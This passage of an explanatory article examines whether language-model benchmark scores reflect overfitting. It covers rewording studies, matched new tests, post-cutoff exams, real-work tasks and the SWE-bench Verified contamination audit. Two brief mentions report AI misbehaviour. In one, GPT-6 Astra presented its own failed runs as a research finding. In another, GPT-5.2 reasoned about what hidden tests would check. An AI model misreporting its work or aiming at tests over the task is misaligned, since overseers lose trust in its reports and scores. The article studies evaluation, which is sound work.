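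Reddy M and Karmakar blame contamination because the drops for indirect descriptions were largest in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, but their own web search doesn't support this explanation. They searched for a sample of MMLU questions and found 13.8 per cent of them online with their answers. The rate was below 13.8 per cent in professional subjects, which include law, and lowest in the humanities, which include ethics.

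### Whether rankings change

A fall in every score matters less to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Lunardi and colleagues compared the models' rankings on the original and reworded questions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95 per cent of pairs kept their order.

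However, the average accuracy of these 34 models ranged from 87 per cent down to the level of guessing, and small changes are unlikely to reorder models that far apart. Rankings were less stable in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open-weight models. A single kind of change to the text altered the order of the six in 63 per cent of cases. Adding quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt disrupted the order most, although this does not change how the question is phrased.

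### A spread of 74.7 points

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. Each problem had an average of about 20 new versions. Some only changed the phrasing or spacing, while others addressed the reader as a chef or a detective, restated the problem as a program, or broke it into a series of smaller questions.

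For each model and benchmark, they calculated two figures:

- **Best case:** the share of problems the model got right in at least one version.
- **Worst case:** the share it got right in every version, including the original.

The gap between the best and worst cases averaged 74.7 percentage points. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4 per cent on the original GSM8K problems, 99.2 per cent in its best case and 38.2 per cent in its worst.

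The spread between how often a model gets at least one version of a problem right (its best case) and how often it gets every version right does not measure a drop in accuracy. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on any version of any problem, and its errors are independent, it will almost always get at least one of 21 versions (the original and 20 rewordings) right, but it will get all 21 right only 34 per cent of the time (0.95²¹). Its spread is 66 points, even though it would score 95 per cent on a test made of any one set of versions. The best case is especially uninformative for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing among four options would get at least one of 21 versions right 99.8 per cent of the time.

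Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose many more right answers than they gain, and conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the particular wording used. The imaginary model shows the same pattern even though no wording is easier for it than any other. It is right on the original and wrong at least once afterwards on 61 per cent of problems, and wrong on the original and right at least once afterwards on 5 per cent. Phi-4's actual figures on GSM8K were 55.2 and 5.8 per cent. A model with a high original score has many right answers that could turn wrong at least once in 20 tries, and few wrong answers that could turn right.

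The comparison of different kinds of change is more useful. Breaking a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, while adding white space did so for 11.7 per cent. The changes that did the most damage were largely the same across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Such similar results would be less likely if the models had memorised different material, so some of the new versions are probably just harder.

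Some of the reworded questions may also have been faulty. One problem gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total. When this problem was split into smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. The paper prints only a shortened form of that version, which contains no measurements. If the full version left them out too, Phi-4 was right. Language models did all the checking in this study, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the results with human judgement.

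### Faulty rewordings and rigid scoring

Human checks don't catch every fault either. Cohen-Inger and colleagues list six questions that one model got right in the original and wrong after rewording. In one, a mathematics problem, the original as printed divides seven by the reciprocal of a number, and the reworded version divides seven by the number itself. Neither version has a whole-number solution, although the problem asks for one. In another, a question about what verdict a murder defendant can expect became a question about the most probable "outcome", which could include a plea bargain. The researchers attribute both errors to the model's dependence on familiar phrases, but the rewording had changed both questions.

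A smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), found drops of 6 to 10 points for two models with 7 billion parameters on ARC, the school science benchmark. Navarro Carranza inspected some of the rewordings by hand and found that they had added or left out information. If 3 per cent of rewordings are unanswerable and a model would otherwise have got them all right, those questions alone lower its score by 3 points, more than most models lost in the C-BOD study.

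Scoring can create a gap as well. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and changed the instructions around them, for instance by labelling the options with numbers instead of letters. With a common automatic scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC's harder questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across 12 sets of instructions. When a second language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation in accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Human markers mostly agreed with the second model's judgements.

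Models were still sensitive to wording after scoring improved. The human markers found that for 27 per cent of questions, a model was right with some instructions and wrong with others. Scoring is also less likely to explain the gap in C-BOD, where both versions had the same instructions and answer options.

### Comparing with people and with unpublished questions

A tester can find out whether a new version is harder by giving it to people, and can check whether the gap persists on questions that no model could have trained on. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) did both in *LINGOLY-TOO*, using 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate something new.

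The researchers replaced the letters of the unfamiliar language consistently rather than rephrasing the puzzles, so that the same reasoning would solve the new version but a model that already knew the language could not recognise it. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, and a careless swap would hide that pattern and might make the puzzle unsolvable. Specialists therefore wrote separate replacement rules for each puzzle, and two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the results.

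The best models scored about 59 per cent on the original puzzles, and none scored above 48 per cent on the altered ones. Khouja and colleagues then randomly assigned 172 people to the original or altered version of six easier puzzles. People who got the altered version scored 5.7 points lower, although they had not memorised any answers. On the same six puzzles, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, scored 5.8 points lower. The new letters alone could therefore account for nearly all of the reasoning models' drop on these puzzles and about two thirds of the average model's. The result may not hold for harder puzzles, which nobody tested on people.

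Khouja and colleagues also obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were online. The models lost about as much on these as on the published ones, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Knowledge of the languages probably matters more. The losses were especially large for puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, at nearly 60 points each. Knowing Finnish is a real skill, but a model can use it to avoid the deduction that the puzzle is supposed to test.

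The C-BOD study has no such control, but its results on a second benchmark hint that its procedure may report overfitting where there is little. Cohen-Inger and colleagues gave six models reworded questions from GPQA, the newer benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology. They believe GPQA is too new and too difficult for overfitting to have had much effect, but four of the six models did significantly worse on the most lightly reworded version, and one Gemma model fell from 34.3 to 29.1 per cent. The procedure labels any significant drop as overfitting, including these.

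A better estimate of overfitting would take the points a model loses when published questions are reworded and subtract the points it loses when unpublished questions are reworded. If a model lost 5 points on the published questions and 4 on equally difficult unpublished questions reworded in the same way, overfitting could explain only about 1 point. None of the large studies of MMLU made this comparison, so their gaps of 2 or 3 points do not show how much of a score is due to overfitting.

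### Overfitting that rewording misses

A model can also be overfit when the gap between its scores on the original and reworded questions is small. Yang and colleagues' models learned test answers from reworded copies of the questions and still did well on the originals, so a rewording test could easily miss their overfitting.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a short puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. When they published the puzzle in May 2024, most models got it wrong more often than not. GPT-4 was almost always right with one choice of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 attempts at each. Models that failed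 could still answer simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total, so they could read the text and add.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples of the puzzle. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for most choices of numbers, and it did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related puzzle with both Alice and Bob. A tester who changed only the name would have concluded that the model had learned to solve such problems. The cause is certain here because the researchers had put the puzzle in the training data themselves.

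Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern in June 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the puzzle had leaked into its training data, but that is less certain because Anthropic released the model only about a month after the puzzle came out, which left little time for a leak.

Reasoning models did better but were still erratic. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59 per cent of the time, although it scored 97 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70 per cent on the later puzzles, and their accuracy changed little when the numbers in the puzzles changed. All of these models are now old.

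### Stronger models

Most of the evidence about rewording concerns small or older models. Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy when questions were reworded. This may be partly because the smaller models scored lower to begin with, and the accuracy of a model that is mostly guessing can't fall much. Among the GPT models they tested, the most accurate one lost the least.

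Romanou and colleagues tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They had GPT-4o reword the questions in three ways and counted only the kind of rewording that lowered each model's score most. Claude lost 0.4 points on average and GPT-5 lost 5.7, while the open-weight models lost between 0 and 1.2. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it might have lost less at a higher setting. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's standardised language may have made some questions easier.

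Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered scores more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5, again counting only the kind that lowered scores most on each benchmark. Experts and a language model had checked that the damaged questions could still be answered. These losses give some indication of how a model will handle careless typing, but they are weak evidence of overfitting, because damaged text is harder to read whether or not the model has seen the question before.

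Both models date from 2025, and none of the large rewording studies covers the leading laboratories' 2026 models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, among other recent models, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 15.8 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 13.3 on 89 programming tasks. However, the testers had changed the requirements or the starting code, so these were new tasks that may also have been harder.

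## Writing new questions and setting new tasks

Rewording a question can miss overfitting if the model recognises the question in any form. A stronger check is to write a second test to the same specification, with different questions on the same material, and give both tests to the same models. New questions that are also as hard as the old ones, like the problem about the café's eggs, are matched new items.

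The score gap is now a model's accuracy on the old questions minus its accuracy on the new ones. It is hard to write a second test exactly as difficult as the first, and a harder second test widens the gap just as overfitting would.

### Why a harder test looks like overfitting

A short sum in Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separates the possible causes of a gap. Let A_old and A_new be a model's accuracy on the two tests. Let P_old be its accuracy on all the questions that the makers of the old test might have drawn, and P_new the same for the new test. Then

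A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new)

The tester sees only the total of the three bracketed terms. The first grows with overfitting to the old questions, the second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new questions, and the third is luck in the choice of new questions.

A longer test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but not the effect of a difference in difficulty between the old and new tests. Suppose half the questions on the old test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones, for a score of 80 per cent. If 70 per cent of the questions on the new test are hard, the same model scores 74 per cent. The 6-point drop looks like overfitting, even though the model has never seen either test.

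### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition, the task of identifying what kind of object a photograph shows. By 2019, researchers had compared systems on the same test photographs for almost ten years and had often adjusted a system's settings to improve its score on them. Many suspected that this had inflated the scores.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test by repeating its original makers' steps. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to pick out those that showed the named object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the researchers used the share who picked it to measure how clearly it showed the object. They then chose 10,000 new photographs with about the same spread of shares as the old ones.

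Every system did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system's score fell from 83 to 72 per cent. With 10,000 photographs, luck could account for only about 1 point of the drop.

The order of the systems barely changed, however, and this counted against overfitting by repeated testing. The newest systems came after the most rounds of adjustment to the old photographs. If those rounds had merely inflated scores, the newest systems should have lost much of their lead on the new ones. Their lead grew slightly instead. AlexNet, an influential early system, scored 56.5 per cent on the old test and 44.0 on the new one, so the best system led it by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new. Across all the systems, this line fitted the results well:

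new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth about 1.1 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder for the systems. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, they built two more tests from the same pool, using photographs that more of the workers had picked. They also checked the labels by hand.

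| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked them (%) | Average change from the old test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 73 | −11.8 |
| Picked by at least 70 per cent of workers | 85 | −3.2 |
| Picked most often for each kind of object | 93 | +2.1 |

Average accuracy changes by almost 14 points from the first row to the last. Overfitting can't explain this, because no system had been tuned on any of these photographs. A tester who built only the third set would have found no sign of a problem.

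The first row is still puzzling, since workers picked the old photographs about as often, 71 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that ten workers give only a rough measure. A photograph that half of all workers would pick has a 17 per cent chance of being picked by at least seven out of ten. If the new pool contained more unclear photographs than the old one, more of them would have got into the test by chance, and the two tests would differ in difficulty despite their similar selection rates.

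The study could not exclude every kind of overfitting. If repeated testing had raised all the scores by the same amount, the ranking would also have stayed the same. The new pictures were not clearly harder for people, either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that the researchers also rebuilt, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for systems as on the corresponding old ones. The same score can therefore indicate different abilities in a system and a person, even if nobody has overfitted to the test.

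### A twin for an arithmetic test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k to closely match GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. People wrote all 1,205 GSM1k problems without help from a language model.

To match GSM8K's difficulty, the researchers counted the arithmetic steps in its solutions and asked writers for new problems with the same spread of steps. The writers saw three GSM8K problems of the required length as examples. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer. The researchers dropped about a third of the 2,108 drafts because the two answers differed. They dropped some other problems to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's.

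They checked the match in three ways:

- **Appearance:** People who had not written the problems looked for the one GSM1k problem in a set of five. They found it 21.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 20.
- **Speed:** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- **Older models:** Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests.

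These checks would have caught a large mismatch but could have missed a small one. Fourteen people are too few to show whether GSM1k is slightly easier, as their speeds suggest, and the two old models were too weak at arithmetic to reveal much. The researchers may also have made GSM1k clearer than GSM8K by dropping problems on which two people disagreed. If GSM1k is easier, the score gaps understate overfitting.

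The largest gap was about 8 percentage points. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version. That pattern is better evidence of overfitting than any single model's gap, because a model that gets 80 per cent of such problems right could show a gap of about 3 points by chance on tests of this length. The best models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, had little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

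Even the models with large gaps could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. The gap therefore lowers the estimate of Phi-2's ability, but its score is still informative.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorised text. A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they calculated each model's probability for GSM8K's test problems, adjusted for length, and compared it with the model's gap. The rank correlation was 0.36. If there were no real link, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 3 times in 100. (They label 0.36 as r² in the abstract, which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but report it as the correlation itself in the main text.)

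Memorised text is therefore probably part of the explanation, but there were clear exceptions. One mathematics model built on Mistral had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they gave the problems a high probability. Llemma's developers had published its training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, so a small leak evidently doesn't always raise a score much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of their model that scored best on the benchmark.

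The best models have small gaps, perhaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or perhaps because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Mistral's strongest model, Mistral Large, was the only one in its family without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral filtered the data for that model alone, so they favour the second explanation.

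A small gap doesn't rule out special preparation, though. The practice on mathematics problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied should also help on GSM1k, which has the same type of problem, so most of the benefit would not appear in the gap. A tester would need other types of problems to find out whether the skill extends further.

GSM1k also works as a check on new models for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept it private at first but committed to publishing it by June 2025, after which developers could train on it.

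### Examinations set after training

Examination boards write new questions every year and try to keep the standard steady, so testers can use these exams instead of writing their own. Testers compare a model's scores on exams published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its main training data ends.

The method has given mixed results. According to *Test of Time* (2025), several earlier studies found that models did worse on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions published after the cutoff. Those questions came straight from public websites. Another 2025 study found no such drop on questions a language model had written from mathematics papers.

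*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compares models' results on the English versions of Poland's final exams for doctors and dentists. The models did not consistently do worse on recent exams. In several cases their 2025 scores were close to their averages for 2020 to 2024, and their 2026 scores were not unusual. Memorisation of past exams is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high scores. The results are weaker evidence about small effects of memorisation, because exams vary in difficulty from year to year and a board may reuse old questions.

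A model's training cutoff date can also mislead. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that got full marks on the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The contest took place in July 2025, six months after the model's stated cutoff. But Google released the model in February 2026, and the cutoff normally applies only to the first and largest stage of training. Developers may use newer material in later stages, so the model could have trained on the exam. Only an exam written after a model's release is certain to be new to it, and even then a model with internet access could look up the answers.

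Another problem is that newer questions may be easier or harder than older ones. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of occupational knowledge, groups its questions by whether their source is older or newer than each model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6 per cent on the older group and 76.5 on the newer, and GPT-5.2 scored 51.0 and 72.6. Memorisation should have helped with the older questions, so the newer ones were presumably easier, or the models did well on them by chance, which is more likely when a group is small. GPT-5.4's newer group had only three questions. *ORQA* reasonably treats these results as a sign that memorisation was not the main influence on scores. But if other differences can shift a score by 17 to 22 points, the comparison could easily miss a 5-point advantage from leaked questions.

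*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's success rate was 74.4 per cent for periods it might have seen in training and 72.8 per cent for later ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 points. According to the study, the effect of contamination could be outside this range, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics.

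The differences are larger when a model can remember an answer but has no reliable way to work it out. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on questions about events, some of which had happened before the models' training data ended. The models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on those. Having seen the result of an election helps a model far more than having seen the answer to an arithmetic problem, which it can solve anyway. Leaving out every question whose result at least one model might have seen also changed the models' ranking considerably. The rankings on all 208 questions and on the remaining 94 had a rank correlation of only 0.53, although chance has more effect in the smaller set.

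Developers make similar comparisons. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI worried that its model might have learned from old software vulnerabilities used in security benchmarks. It therefore built a new version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lead was not confined to old material. But the comparison doesn't show how much higher either model scored on the old vulnerabilities than on the new ones. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could not have memorised.

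### Tasks taken from real work

New exams still resemble old ones. Testers can check whether a model's skill carries over to tasks less like exams by giving it work that people are paid to do.

Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs AI benchmarks, set models tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would also expect an employee to meet, and a model that meets 65 per cent of them scores 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work at that level would still be rejected or sent back for revision.

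In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. On Epoch's own tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

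GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, had also averaged 65 per cent in the October round. The newer model scored several points higher on the index but was apparently no better at the work, unless the tasks or the marking had become stricter. So two models with equal benchmark scores can differ widely at work, and a higher score does not necessarily mean better work.

These are signs of limited transfer, meaning that skill on the benchmarks carries over only partly to the work. They do not prove overfitting, because Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather the background it needs, judge what matters and notice when something has gone wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A model could make this mistake even if it were good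 at solving new mathematics problems.

An index can also hide differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the overall index. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone who needs a model only for software engineering may therefore be better served by Claude Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

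Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite poor results in software engineering. Epoch's comparison used only about a dozen tasks, so changing a few might have narrowed or reversed its 17-point gap. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so its averages leave out some work that models already do well.

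Overfitting may still contribute. Hong and colleagues list it among the reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects, along with the habit of testing only what is easy to mark. To estimate how much it contributes, Epoch would need new questions matched to those in its index's benchmarks. If GPT-6.2 Astra's scores dropped much more than Fable 5.2's on the new questions, overfitting would become a good explanation for the gap at work.

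Two members of Epoch AI's staff disagree about how surprising such gaps should be. On the organisation's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argues that a model that does well on GPQA can generally answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, and that the benchmark never measured anything more. Tom Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50 per cent on such questions to affect the economy much more than those models did. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark. Both could be right, since a score can accurately measure a skill that is less useful than people expected.

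Evidence from paid work also suggests real progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. Even the best system still failed most projects, but an increase this large is hard to explain by better recall of test questions.

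Training on the same type of task as the test can raise scores here too. Burnham points out that a laboratory might buy a set of training exercises that happens to resemble a secret test it has never seen.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore the strongest evidence against the idea that AI only repeats answers from its training data.

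One of them concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof by the company's AI. The written version is 1,147 pages long. In a computer-checked proof, a program called Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it, so an argument that only looks like a proof does not pass.

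The other is a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008, which researchers had had 18 years to prove. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved it by the third day of work.

The training data surely contained useful material that human mathematicians also rely on, such as earlier theorems, standard methods and failed attempts. But a system that could only match questions to stored answers would have had no answer to retrieve, and rewording or translating old problems would not have produced a proof either. These systems' mathematical ability went beyond any set of test questions.

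OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, after helping to solve long-open problems. Its success on those problems makes it more believable that the score reflects real skill. But the model could still have seen some of the questions, and leaked answers can raise even a very able model's score, so the proofs do not show how much overfitting contributed to the result.

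News reports cover the problems that AI solved but seldom mention how many others it tried and failed to solve, so they don't give a success rate either. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems deals with this by fixing a list of unsolved problems in advance, so that failures count as well. The mathematicians who contribute a problem also supply a program that can check a solution, although they don't know the solution themselves. Burnham adds that mathematicians want these particular problems solved, so a solution is valuable even if the model can do nothing else.

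## Checking whether a model has seen the answers: SWE-bench Verified

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a test can ask it for the answers. If the model reproduces details that could not be guessed, those details were in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a check of this kind on one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks were faulty, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

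### Five hundred repaired bugs

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software, users report a bug by opening an "issue". Someone then writes a fix, usually with tests to confirm that it works. In 2023, researchers built a benchmark called SWE-bench from 2,294 such issues in 12 open-source projects written in Python. A model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

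A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set already passes and should keep passing, which helps catch fixes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, three to a task. They rejected 68.3 per cent, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could fail a correct fix. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of these and 16 per cent of the original benchmark.

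SWE-bench Verified was much closer to real work than earlier programming benchmarks, which consisted mostly of small, self-contained puzzles. In a review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) called it one of the best public tests of AI programming systems. They also pointed out that an experienced engineer could finish about 90 per cent of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half of all the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django.

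OpenAI used the benchmark to track and forecast how well its models could work on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Outside forecasters used it too. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that the best systems would score 87 per cent by the beginning of 2026.

The risk of contamination was clear from the start, because anyone can download the 12 projects, including the fixes. OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably trained on them.

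### Tests that fail correct fixes

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause lay in the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent).

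In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a good solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from a tool called Pylint look for a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three issues, but the task describes only one. Another 5.1 per cent of the tasks had assorted faults.

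The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500, still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Brand and Denain had estimated after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have tests that are too easy to pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

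### Asking a model for the fix

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve.

In one example, from Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, a setting that programmers can switch on. This parameter is not in the task description, so a programmer who had only the description could write a good solution, give the setting another name and fail. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that `edit_only` had been "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. It inferred that the code it was given might date from just before that change, and decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

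OpenAI thinks this information came from Django's published release notes. If so, GPT-5.2 may never have been trained on the benchmark's copy of the task, but its training data still included information about the fix that the task was supposed to withhold. A person who knew recent versions of Django well would have had the same advantage.

To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's identification number, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details from each model and could change its approach depending on the replies. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply added to the conversation. The strongest cases were also checked to make sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

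All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task's text, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from the fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers. A good programmer could have worked out that tiny fix from the bug report, but not from the identification number alone.

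Recall of this kind proves exposure because the details are arbitrary. Naming the right file is much weaker evidence. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each task to a model a piece at a time and watch for the model to produce information they had not yet given it. The researchers report that every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65 per cent of tasks, but this includes cases where the model only named a file or function involved in the fix. Models recalled code from the fix, or details of the tests, on more than 18 per cent of tasks.

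*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the correct file up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53 per cent on projects outside it. The lower figure is safer to rely on. Models can evidently often guess where a bug is from how programmers usually organise their code.

A model that recalls nothing may still have seen the task. The questioner may not have found the right prompt, or the model may recognise a fix once it sees the code, even if it couldn't recite that fix beforehand. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another programming benchmark, compares models' successful solutions with the original ones and finds little overlap, but it doesn't claim that this rules out contamination. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled, so we can't use its results to rank the three models by how much they had seen.

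### Two errors in opposite directions

Faulty tests lower a score by rejecting correct fixes, while memorised fixes raise it. Together, these effects can obscure a model's ability. As a hypothetical example, suppose 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, the other 418 are sound, and two models each pass 400 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks it can work out | 400 | 280 |
| Sound tasks it passes only from memory | 0 | 70 |
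| Faulty tasks it passes from memory | 0 | 50 |
| Score on the benchmark (%) | 80 | 80 |
| Sound tasks it can work out (%) | 96 | 67 |

A reader who took 80 per cent as each model's ability would underrate model A by 16 percentage points and overrate model B by 13. The reader could not tell from the score which model was underrated and which was overrated.

The two errors also reinforce each other. As with the wrong answer key for Maria's pencils, a faulty test favours a model that has seen the expected answer. Once the leading models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, their scores differ mainly on the faulty ones. OpenAI therefore concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

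OpenAI's reviewers faulted 82 tasks, so a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, which must therefore have passed more than 50 of the faulted tasks. It may have memorised the answers, or it may have inferred what the tests required from each project's conventions. The reviewers had also described some of these tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

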